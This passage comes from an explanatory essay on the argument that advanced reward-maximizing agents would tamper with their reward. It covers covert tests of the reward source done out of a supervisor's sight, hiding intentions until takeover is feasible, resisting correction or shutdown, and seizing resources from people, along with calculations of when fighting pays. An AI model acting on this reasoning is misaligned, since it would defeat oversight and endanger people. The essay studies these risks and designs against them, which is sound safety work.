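(Two further assumptions concern what the agent could do after the test, and whether people could stop it.)

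Cohen and Hutter trace reinforcement learning back to a question that the pathologist William Thompson asked in 1933. How should a doctor assign two untested treatments to successive patients to cure the most people? Trying the less promising treatment may deprive one patient of a cure, but the knowledge helps everyone still waiting, so the trial is worth more when more patients are waiting. The agent with the sheet of paper must likewise weigh the reward it might lose by experimenting against the later benefit of what it learns.

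Suppose it earns 0.5 a step by doing its job. It gives the proximal model a prior probability of p and the distal model the remaining 1 − p. The test takes one step. If the distal model is true, the agent loses 0.5, which is one step's pay, and goes back to work. If the proximal model is true, the agent gets 1 in that step and in every later one, which is 0.5 a step more than before. Over a horizon of H steps, testing changes its expected reward by

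p × 0.5 × H − (1 − p) × 0.5

and this is positive when

H > (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.01, testing is worthwhile if the horizon is longer than 99 steps. With p = 0.001, the horizon must be longer than 999 steps. At one step a minute, these thresholds are less than 2 hours and less than 17 hours. The designers know how the test will turn out, but the agent doesn't, and p measures the agent's uncertainty.

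More generally, if the job pays r a step and a test costs c when the distal model is true, testing pays when

H > (1 − p)/p × c/(1 − r)

The effects of the prior, the reward risked on the test and the reward the agent already earns multiply. The agent needs a horizon ten times as long if the test risks ten times as much reward, and roughly ten times as long if the prior is a tenth as large. Already earning a high reward also discourages testing, because it leaves less to gain. At p = 0.01, an agent that earns 0.9 a step and risks 0.5 on the test needs 495 steps instead of 99.

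In Cohen's example of a test not worth running, an agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. By the first formula, the test would be worth running only if the agent had a horizon of a billion steps, or about 1,900 years at one step a minute. With a horizon of five steps, p would have to be above 1/6.

Small values of p are enough only because the agent can look at the result and go back to work. If it had to leave the paper in place for the whole horizon, it would lose 0.5 at every step if the distal model were true, and p would have to exceed 1/2 however long the horizon was. Ring and Orseau's thresholds were high because they compared using the box permanently with never using it.

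### Whether the agent would think of the camera

Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one fifty times before moving on to the next. To score above a certain level, the agent has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what brings reward and testing those guesses. The Oxford article quotes his more general reason, which is that if people can work out some possible ways that rewards depend on actions, a very advanced agent should notice them too. Readers who followed the story of the box understood both hypotheses, so an agent at least as good at forming hypotheses as they are would presumably think of them.

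Developers now test something close to the video-game case. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of turn-based games with no instructions or stated objective, so the player has to infer what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of the games in September 2026, using a setup that lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for the same games that heads for states where its current model of the game predicts something useful, partly to test the prediction. So some machines can form and test hypotheses about an unknown goal. These hypotheses concern the objects and rules inside a game, however, and a high score does not show that a system would also form hypotheses about the computer that keeps the score.

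The more serious doubt is whether an agent needs hypotheses about reward at all. Cohen concedes that training could produce a policy that does certain narrow tasks well without reasoning, while acting, about what it ought to do. The assumption that an agent needs such hypotheses is meant for agents that do general, economically useful work and have to learn new tasks as they come up. Even such an agent might learn what a task requires from instructions or examples, without ever considering what its reward depends on. Whether training makes reward an agent's goal is a separate dispute.

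### Whether it would run the test

Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to yield agents that weigh the value of information, either because designers build this in or because a search through many policies finds it. But Cohen warns that this assumption "doesn't have to be true", and has designed an agent that violates it.

Trained agents do sometimes settle on one of two hypotheses without checking. One example from the interview is a game in which the agent must reach a star that is always on the right-hand side of the screen during training. The agent may learn to go right, and keep going right when the star is somewhere else. Cohen regards this as a failure of open-mindedness that limits how advanced such an agent can become, since a better agent would try the more likely interpretation and then update on the reward. But Cohen suspects that in some of these experiments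 the agent stops receiving reward once its surroundings change, so it has nothing to update on.

Even an agent that plans perfectly may never run the test that would distinguish reward from what it stands for. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI. For any computable policy, such as "sort parcels and never touch the camera", they add a special environment to the agent's hypotheses. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary mixture of hypotheses. The first time the agent deviates, the reward drops to 0 permanently. They call a prior dogmatic if it gives this environment most of the weight.

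While the agent obeys, it gets no evidence against the special environment, because that environment's predictions match those of the ordinary ones. The special environment's weight therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number fixed in advance, and the agent can expect an average reward of at most ε/(1 + ε) per step from deviating. With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that touching the camera would end its reward, and it can expect at most about 0.09 per step from touching it. It will obey if it can expect 0.5 per step from doing so.

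Leike and Hutter show that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a prior of this kind that makes it the only optimal policy. An AIXI agent can therefore be one that never touches the camera. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a dogmatic prior can prevent an agent from taking even one exploratory action, and that the agent keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

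The risk of permanent punishment also affects whether a test is worthwhile, because the expected loss grows with the horizon. Suppose the agent described earlier, which earns 0.5 a step, assigns probability s to losing all reward from the test onward, whichever model is true. Even with an unlimited horizon, it will test only if s is less than p/(1 + p), which is close to p when p is small. If p = 0.01, raising s from 0 to 0.005 increases the horizon it needs from 99 steps to 199. If s is 0.01, it won't test at any horizon.

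It is hard to judge how serious a problem this is for Cohen and colleagues. Leike and Hutter describe their bad priors as "unlucky or adversarial choices", and they build the dogmatic prior by hand around a policy chosen in advance. It would be a strange coincidence if an agent's natural prior deterred it from covering the camera and from little else, and an agent deterred from every deviation from its policy would not be very capable.

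*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, eases the problem of too little exploration. But it also makes the dangerous experiment of showing the camera a 1 more likely. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. With p = 0.01, it would act on the proximal model about once in a hundred draws, and would then show the camera a 1 without first considering whether the information was worth getting.

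### How implausible the camera hypothesis may seem

The assumption about bias requires only that the agent not dismiss the proximal model. The agent need not favor it. Cohen and Hutter write that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world should find both models plausible.

The strength of an agent's bias toward the distal model can be measured in bits. AIXI favors hypotheses with short programs. Under a common choice of prior, which Leike and Hutter state in their paper, each additional bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its weight. If the proximal model takes k more bits to describe than the distal one, the odds against it are 2ᵏ to 1, and the agent in the worked example will test which model is correct when its horizon exceeds 2ᵏ steps. A 10-bit difference therefore requires a horizon of more than 1,024 steps, and a 30-bit difference requires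 more than a billion.

This is why Cohen concedes that the assumption would probably fail for an agent that only plays chess. The distal model is that reward comes from winning at chess. The proximal model is that there is a planet with a computer on it, that the computer is simulating a game, and that reward comes when the computer evaluates the game as won. The proximal model takes far more than thirty extra bits to describe. A rational agent in this position would take the distal model for granted and spend no time on the question. It would still be a reward maximizer, but it would pursue reward only by playing chess.

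The parcel robot differs because it already has to model people, screens and cameras to do its job. Once its model includes these, specifying the camera's reading as the source of reward takes few additional bits. It might even take fewer than specifying a well-sorted parcel, which is a vaguer concept. Cohen makes the same point about agents whose work requires an understanding of computers and infrastructure. By this argument, the danger grows as agents do more useful work in the real world, and an impressive record in closed games is little evidence of whether an agent is dangerous.

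However, the number of bits depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, so evidence eventually makes up for a poor choice. They show that AIXI has no such guarantee. With the box and the camera, for example, ordinary evidence never separates the two models, so an accidental bias of thirty bits on the first day would still be there years later. A trained neural network doesn't even have an explicit prior from which to read the number.

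Designers might also create a bias on purpose. One interviewer proposed covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards were not real. Cohen imagined a button that marks a reward as false. The agent can then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button, and this fits the new data as well as the distal model does. Still, Cohen thought that many such moves might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and wanted people to investigate this.

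If each complication added twenty bits to the proximal model, the odds against it would rise by a factor of about a million each time. But nobody knows whether a button adds twenty bits or two, and a new hypothesis that got around all the complications with one short rule would avoid the accumulated penalty.

*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* proposes a prior that penalizes world-models for using memory. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory the model needs during an episode of the agent's work. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. The penalty is meant to suppress models in which the agent could raise its reward through the outside world. The paper's safety proof assumes that these models need more memory because they have to keep track of the outside world. The evidence for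 this assumption is modest. Among agents that performed above the median on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory.

### Whether the test would be cheap

Cohen argues that a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. The agent needs only one, so anyone who denies this assumption has to argue that every possible experiment would sacrifice a lot. That is plausible in chess, where the agent can only move pieces, and Cohen found it hard to imagine how pawn moves could send a message to whoever was watching. A robot with arms and a view of its own camera has many more options. The assumption also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Cohen accepts that it could fail for a myopic agent, because even a short experiment uses up a large part of the time such an agent cares about.

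The main reason to think a test could lose an agent a lot of reward is that people might react to it. Cohen observes that if an agent interfered with its reward and people noticed, they would make a fuss and turn it off. This explains why an agent would not settle for a small, visible takeover of its reward, but it also applies to experiments. A robot that holds up a card in front of its supervisor risks losing all its future reward. That risk is the s in the earlier calculation, and here there is a good reason to include it. If the robot gives the proximal model a probability of 0.01, a 1% chance of permanent shutdown is enough to deter it from testing.

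Supervision therefore discourages the test, at least while the agent doubts that the camera matters. But it deters only tests that people would notice. The robot could let a parcel block the lens for a second while the supervisor is at lunch, and few people would switch off a robot for that.

The agent might not have to run an experiment to tell the two models apart, because errors can occur without its help. Cameras misread digits, and screens catch the light. If the supervisor types 0.3 and the program reads it as 0.8, the agent receives 0.8. If the agent can also find out what was on the screen, such as from a second camera or the supervisor's complaint about the mistake, it learns what the experiment would have shown. Both models fit the agent's history only until the channel first makes an error that the agent can detect.

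## Why an agent with full reward would still remove threats and gather resources

Once the parcel robot has learned that its reward is whatever number the camera records, it can hold up a card showing a 1 and receive the maximum every minute. It can then raise its total only by keeping the card there longer. Ring and Orseau had already found this in a special case, where a reward maximizer with a delusion box acted like an agent whose only aim was to survive. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne go further and conclude that a capable enough agent would outcompete people for energy.

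### The fortress and the comet

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the best way to maximize the number the camera sees, if possible, is to take over the world and use all available resources to keep control of that number. One of the interviewers suggested that the agent could just seal off its surroundings, show the camera its pieces of paper and keep people out. Cohen objected that a comet might come.

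Cohen expects a reward-maximizing agent to guard against even remote dangers, such as a comet, if doing so raises its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure means getting no reward at all, this improvement adds 0.9 years of full reward on average, so the agent should give up any smaller amount of reward to get it. People feel that using a lot of energy is bad in itself, but Cohen finds it unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent that picks actions only to maximize reward.

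Cohen says in the University of Oxford's summary that the agent can always put more energy into building an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, and always will. People need some of that energy to grow food.

People therefore both threaten the agent's reward and compete with it for energy. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) stress the threat in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, writing that an agent could secure maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime by taking over the world and "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it (read: people)". Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is closer to the concern about resources, since it suggests that stable wireheading could require control of all existing infrastructure. If people could credibly promise never to touch the card, they would no longer be a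 threat, but they would still be using energy that the agent could put into comet defense.

An agent may keep seeking security even if its goal is limited. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. After it has apparently made ten, it still does better by making more certain that there are ten than by stopping. The guide also lists conditions that weaken this conclusion, including risk aversion and short time horizons.

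According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent that intended to seize control of its reward would have to wait until it had a workable takeover plan, hiding its intentions and acquiring power in the meantime. It might not even pursue reward before then, except to avoid suspicion. Cohen likewise expects an agent that can't take over to avoid anything that looks bad. The argument is therefore hard to test by watching an agent that is still weak, because years of good behavior would be consistent with it.

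### How much security is worth

A simple model shows when more security is worth having. Suppose control of the reward channel brings a reward of 1 a step, and after each step the agent has a probability h of losing control permanently. It is certain of the first reward, has a probability of 1 − h of getting the second, and so on. Over m steps it can expect

1 + (1 − h) + … + (1 − h)ᵐ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − h)ᵐ)/h

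The table gives this total for different risks and horizons.

| Risk of losing control at each step | Horizon of 10 steps | Horizon of 1,000 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.56 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.96 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10.00 | 952 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 10.00 | 995 | 100,000 |

An agent that looks 10 steps ahead gains only 0.4 steps' worth of reward by cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% per step, so it would not give up one step of reward to do it. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead gains 532 from the same cut. It could spend the first 500 steps earning nothing while it improved its defenses and, provided nobody stopped it during that time, still expect about 394 from the remaining 500. If it left the risk at 1%, it would expect about 100 from all 1,000 steps.

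With the 1,000-step horizon, however, each further cut is worth less. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 319, and going from there to 0.001% adds only 43. Suppose the agent has to fight people for its security, and that winning moves it down one row of the table while losing leaves it with nothing. The fight is worth starting when the chance of winning is greater than the agent's present total divided by its total after a victory. For the agent with 1,000 steps, this threshold is 16% in the first row (100/632), 66% in the second and 96% in the third. For the agent with 10 steps, it is already 96% in the first row.

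If the horizon is unlimited, the gains never shrink, and a 10% chance of winning is always enough to justify fighting. With a finite horizon, the gains start to shrink only when the average wait for an interruption, 1/h steps, is longer than the horizon. An agent that people could easily switch off may therefore have reason to fight at poor odds, while one that is already safe for as long as it cares about has little to gain. Cohen similarly remarks that an agent almost certain of full reward forever should be wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as breaking apart its own computer, because something might go wrong. The same caution would count against starting a war.

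It also limits the energy argument. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps ahead of it and faces a one-in-a-million risk at each step, and that seizing the energy people use for farming would cut that risk by 1%. The agent would gain 0.005 of one step's reward. A 1 in 200,000 chance of losing everything in the attempt would cancel that gain. More energy always helps a little, as Cohen says, but the agent will take it from people only if doing so is almost risk-free.

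### Whether the agent could win

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to test where its reward comes from. The last two concern what it could then achieve:

5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

No theory rules out a takeover of the world by a machine that can write software and send messages to anyone, but this is weak evidence for a takeover. No theory rules out one company buying every farm on Earth either, and few people would call that probable. When an interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is very hard. But those groups faced opponents about as clever as themselves, and assumption 6 concerns an agent much cleverer than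 its opponents.

Assumption 6 is hard to deny, largely because of how Cohen defines "sufficiently advanced". Cohen explained in 2022 that it means capable enough to take over the world if the AI wanted to, so an agent that couldn't beat people isn't a counterexample, because it wasn't sufficiently advanced. Cohen more or less accepted this, and said the assumption is effectively that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept.

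The argument supports the conclusion that an agent that maximizes reward over a long horizon would take over the world if it could. This is a substantial claim, because many people think a machine with that power might have no interest in using it. But the argument gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a machine, or when. Cohen does not claim that an AI with only human-level ability would be dangerous in this way, and he told the interviewers it was plausible, though not particularly likely, that sufficiently advanced agents were another 80 years off.

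The ability to take over, as defined, is also a matter of degree, since an agent might have it and still face a one-in-ten chance of failing. By the calculation above, that agent would try to take over if people could easily switch it off, and would hold back if its reward was already nearly secure.

### The objection that the machine would be idle

Some people argue that a machine that can wirehead, or give itself full reward, has no reason to do anything else. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes a tongue-in-cheek tweet in which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed that a superintelligent AI would never take on anything more difficult than tampering with its own reward.

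*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post in a series that tries to present arguments against AI risk charitably, argues that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would find it easier to bribe somebody to change its source code, or to aim gamma rays at its own memory.

The fullest defense of the view that such an agent would eventually do nothing is Menezes (2016), *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. It describes a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered tiles. An ordered grid scores 100 minus the number of moves, and the program can solve the puzzle in two moves, for a score of 98. Menezes then lets the program rewrite its scoring rule. No score can beat infinity, so the program makes every position score infinity and stops working on the puzzle. Menezes argues that any designed superintelligence will eventually do the same, and that only things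 that evolved have a drive to survive. Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, similarly accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Menezes's puzzle program, however, is not a reward maximizer. It searches for the position with the best score, and once it reaches that position it has nothing left to collect. Because that score is infinite, later rewards could not increase it, so the program would gain nothing by surviving longer. A machine that receives at most 1 at each step can collect more reward in a thousand steps than in ten, which gives it a reason to keep going without any evolved instinct.

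Cohen argued in an interview that an agent would still have reason to take over the world after changing its code to give itself full reward, because if it did nothing else, it could expect people to shut it down the next day. The interviewers had objected that changing a line of code takes less sophistication than building a comet defense. But a reward maximizer prefers an easier plan only if that plan brings more reward.

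A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that if an AI hacks its reward directly, people will turn it off within days, but if it first builds another AI to maximize its reward, it can stay at the maximum until the sun burns out. The second AI would be very busy even if the first were as idle as Bach imagines. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which takes no position on whether the arguments for extinction succeed, notes that a wireheaded AI might best achieve its goal by surviving for a long time, or perhaps by running many copies of itself at high speed.

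A further objection is that the machine could hack its own beliefs, either by making itself certain that it was safe or, as an interviewer suggested, by forgetting every occasion on which it had received less than full reward. Cohen replied that this would not maximize reward under any model of the world consistent with the agent's past data. The agent has to judge the change using the beliefs it holds before making it, and according to those beliefs, feeling safe won't prevent a shutdown.

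The objection that an agent with full reward would stay idle does hold for some agents. A myopic agent may have no reason to protect future reward, and the same may be true of an agent that has fixed its utility at 1 even for the time after shutdown. An agent might also have nothing left to protect if its horizon is a fixed number of steps and it can control its own clock, because it could run through all the steps in a second.

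An idle machine is also useless to its owners, who would probably switch it off, close the loophole and try again. Menezes believes that better protection of the utility function makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because the machine has more time to do harm before it makes itself inert. But this follows only if machines that defeat the protection become inert.

### Buying cooperation with reward

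If the agent is dangerous because it might lose its reward, people could try guaranteeing the reward. Cohen describes a similar bargain between AIs. When an interviewer asked whether several AIs of similar ability might restrain one another, Cohen replied that AIs guarding people against a more advanced AI would take control of their own reward if they could. The more advanced AI could offer to run a program that would take over the world and secure maximal reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful AIs would probably also cooperate, since one comet defense system protects them both. But if full reward takes so few resources to provide, people can offer it too.

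*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes such an offer in detail. It suggests that developers give an AI most of what it wants, where this costs little, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. In the paper's example, an AI named Alex is very cheap to satisfy because it wants developers to compute a training update from a reward of 1 and doesn't care whether they ever use the updated model.

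To set the payment, developers run honest experiments on real tasks. They look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with some neutral outcome in the remaining 1% of cases. They then pay this amount after every task on which the AI appears to cooperate, with an optional bonus for good work. If all of the AI's unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only when

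chance of success > 0.99 × probability that the developers will keep paying

An AI that trusts the developers completely would need a 99% chance of success, while one that thinks they are as likely as not to keep their word would need about a 50% chance.

In the interruption model, this is harder over a long horizon because small risks add up. A guaranteed reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps is worth 1,000, and no risky takeover can beat it. But if the agent believes there is a 0.1% chance at each step that people will permanently stop giving the reward, the expected total falls to 632. If a successful takeover would reduce that risk to 0.01% per step, the agent should attempt one when its chance of success is above 66%.

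Bargaining therefore looks most promising with agents that care only about the present task, which also have the least reason to take over. Redwood Research's experiments assume that developers can satisfy the AI separately on each task. The energy argument also makes bargaining harder with long-horizon agents, because people cannot promise that no comet will come. They could offer to build a defense system, but an agent with a long enough horizon would always benefit from a better one.

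An old objection to this kind of control, raised in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), is that a superintelligence might not trust people to deliver a promised reward or to notice that it had done what they asked. The 2026 proposal concedes that an AI could reasonably suspect its developers of having planted its beliefs, including the belief that they have always delivered its promised rewards. It also concedes that the method does not work indefinitely, since AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

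Satisfying an AI's desire for reward might even make matters worse. If the AI cares mostly about reward but also has a small ambition to gain power, that ambition could then direct its behavior. A satisfied AI might also stop trying hard at its work. Commenters on drafts of the proposal disagreed most about this point. Some saw no reason to expect any loss of effort, and others thought the loss would almost certainly make the proposal fail. Training could restore the effort, but it might also leave the AI dissatisfied with an amount of reward it used to accept.

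Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how even an AI with modest wishes might come to use force. It expresses some doubt that wanting reward on a single task would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But taking what the AI wants could become more reliable than depending on people, who are unpredictable and may be living through a chaotic shift in the balance of power. Modest wishes also make an AI easy to bribe, because anyone who hopes to seize power can promise it the same reward.

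What the AI counts as its reward therefore matters as much as giving it that reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that AIs that care only about the return on a single action may be less likely to attempt a takeover than those that care about a whole episode of work. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving an AI a relatively safe motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, in the hope that training will strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. Developers would then satisfy the motive when they use the AI. Neither idea helps with an agent that already plans to maximize reward over many years.

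### Cohen's estimate

In 2022 Cohen used the argument to estimate the risk from AI for a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. Cohen put the chance that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, given that somebody deploys human-level AI by 2070. To reach this figure, Cohen listed the ways people might survive, gave each a deliberately optimistic probability, and added them up.

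| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous kinds of advanced AI and enforce the ban | 20% |
| Some group stops everyone else with conventional means or less advanced AI | 15% |
| Some group stops everyone else with advanced AI that avoids at least one of the six assumptions | 13% |
| Hardly anyone is careless with advanced agents, even where the law allows it | 3% |
| Careless developers run such agents, but at least one assumption fails for every one of them | 10% |

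These add up to 61%, which leaves 39%. Adding the probabilities assumes that no two of the five can happen together, so it gives the highest chance of survival that the individual figures allow. The estimate is cautious in that respect, although the figures are one person's judgments.

Cohen is much less cautious about the argument itself. All of the remaining 39% counts as catastrophe because, in Cohen's view, the 2022 article shows that people would not survive an agent that meets the six assumptions. A reader who thinks catastrophe is 80% likely in those cases would put the risk at 31% instead. Cohen set out to show that the risk was above 35%, which holds only if the reader is at least 90% sure that the assumptions lead to catastrophe.

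At least one reader could see how the six assumptions might lead an advanced agent to interfere with its reward, but not how "catastrophic consequences" followed from them alone. The complaint is fair. The assumptions describe what the agent would learn and whether it could win a conflict. They do not include long-term planning, so Cohen restricts the estimate to agents that plan that way. They also do not establish that the agent would do better by fighting people than by living alongside them.

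*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines this last gap for any agent that regards its goal as settled. If people might override the agent, it can expect to achieve less of its goal, so it has a reason to make an override less likely. It could do this by removing people, but it could also comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence what they decide. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each option. Clark therefore concedes that knowing the direction of the incentive, but not its size, isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

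## Agent designs for which the argument fails

The argument assumes an agent that maximizes the reward it receives over a long future. Designers can avoid the conclusion by giving the agent something else to maximize. Ring and Orseau did this with the knowledge seeker, which mostly does not use the delusion box. Designers can also keep the reward but limit the agent by shortening its horizon, making it wary of anything unfamiliar, or keeping its behavior close to what people already trust.

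### Paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward, however capable it becomes. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, which shows what can affect what in a decision. A square stands for a choice the agent makes, a diamond for the quantity it maximizes, and a circle for any other relevant variable. A solid arrow shows that one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

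A small diagram for the parcel robot has four shapes. The square is the robot's action and the diamond is its reward. One circle is where the parcels end up, and the other is the reward function, here the program that reads the camera image. The action can affect the parcels, and it can also affect the program if the robot can get at the computer. Both affect the reward, so there are two paths:

action → parcels → reward

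action → reward function → reward

The designers want the robot to use only the path through the parcels. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its choices to the quantity it maximizes. If the designers can remove the path through the reward function, the robot therefore has no reason to tamper with the program. But a path in the diagram doesn't establish that the robot has an incentive to tamper, because an arrow means only that influence is possible. For example, a robot whose program already gives full reward for everything has both paths and still no reason to tamper.

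### Judging the future by the present reward function

The path through the reward function disappears if the agent scores every future it imagines with the function it has now. That function was in place before the agent chose, so no choice can affect it. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at step t, and Fₜ for the reward function in force at that step. At step k, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

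Fₖ₊₁(Sₖ₊₁) + Fₖ₊₂(Sₖ₊₂) + … + Fₘ(Sₘ)

and the modified agent maximizes the expected value of

Fₖ(Sₖ₊₁) + Fₖ(Sₖ₊₂) + … + Fₖ(Sₘ)

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who needed it for the Gödel machine.

The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, the agent earns 1 for every diamond in the area and loses 1 for every rock. The grid also has two switches. Stepping on one switches the value of a rock between −1 and +1, and stepping on the other does the same for diamonds.

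Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and 100 steps remain. The agent could spend 10 steps pushing the diamond into the goal area and then collect 1 a step, for a total of 90. Or it could step on the rock switch and push in everything. If that takes 30 steps, and we ignore what the agent earns along the way, it then collects 3 a step for 70 steps, for a total of 210. A standard agent steps on the switch. The modified agent predicts the same events but scores them with its current reward function, in which a rock counts −1. The full goal area is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 a step, or −70 in total, so the agent leaves the switch alone and fetches the diamond. Step 3 of the chain fails because changing the reward function no longer brings more of what the agent maximizes.

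In this example the present function happens to be right. Everitt and colleagues also consider a grid on which it starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. A user stands on one of the squares and corrects the function whenever the agent passes. Four designs then behave differently:

| Agent | What it does on this grid |
|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
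| Uses its present function and foresees how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if it will always act on it | Passes the user, leaves the switches alone and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the function the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that foresees changes to its reward function is the 2016 paper's "realistic" agent, which resists correction. In this example, it predicts that after a correction it would push diamonds, which is a bad outcome under its current reward function. Its diagram has a longer path, from its action to the next reward function, to its next action, to the rocks, and then to the reward under its current function.

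The agent that plans as if its reward function will never change is wrong about its own future by design. It no longer takes the longer path, and it has no reason to interfere with the user or seek the user out. On this grid the user stands on its route, but if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on collecting rocks. It also wouldn't protect a good reward function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

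Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that familiar learning algorithms may differ in whether they account for future changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may account for them, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next step, may ignore them.

Both designs require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also contain no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

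The agent that learns the user's intentions treats the right reward function as a fact it cannot change. Its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, although Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. A harder problem is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A variant avoids this by predicting which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy. But it will ignore any correction the user would not have made in that hypothetical case.

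### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

None of this helps if the agent can feed its reward function false information, because the current function will give reward for that information just as a later version would. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, and they stay there as it moves. A standard agent covers all four squares of its view with pictures and walks to the goal area.

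One remedy is to base reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a reward function could give reward only while the agent follows that sequence, so taping up a picture would end the reward. But a designer who knew the right sequence could program it directly.

Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, an approach that Everitt and colleagues analyze. Suppose the agent has just taped up four pictures of diamonds in view of its camera. It remembers doing this and what the floor looked like before, so it might believe there is a 98% chance that the goal area is empty and a 2% chance that it contains one diamond. A reward of 1 per expected diamond would then be 0.02 a step, whereas a reward based on the camera image would be 4. The agent has to fetch a diamond to raise its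 belief-based reward.

Such an agent uses its camera only as a source of evidence about the thing it cares about, so Cohen's experiment with the sheet of paper would teach it nothing except that paper can block a camera.

The agent might then tamper with its beliefs. The same solution applies: the agent judges the future with its current predictive model. It can either foresee or ignore later changes to that model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores these changes has no instrumental goal to influence its model, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

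The approach shifts the difficulty to interpreting the agent's beliefs. One predictive model might encode 90% confidence that the goal area is full as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. The beliefs must also include the relevant fact. Tracking the real diamond helps a model predict observations if the pictures covering the camera lens can later be removed. Otherwise, no future observation would depend on the diamond, and a model trained to predict observations could stop tracking it.

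Even a perfect solution to both kinds of tampering leaves the ordinary problem of choosing a good reward function, as well as other motives for seizing control. A robot whose goal is to have real parcels sorted for the next million years would still have reason to avoid being switched off and to guard against comet impacts. Everitt and colleagues restrict their claims to tampering and to agents that keep learning while they act, which excludes models that stop learning once deployed.

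### A test on small learning agents

For years the idea of judging changes by one's present values was mostly theoretical. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned it into a training method for small neural networks. Their agent learns to predict its rewards. When a reward differs from the prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It scores the behavior of both copies with its present estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

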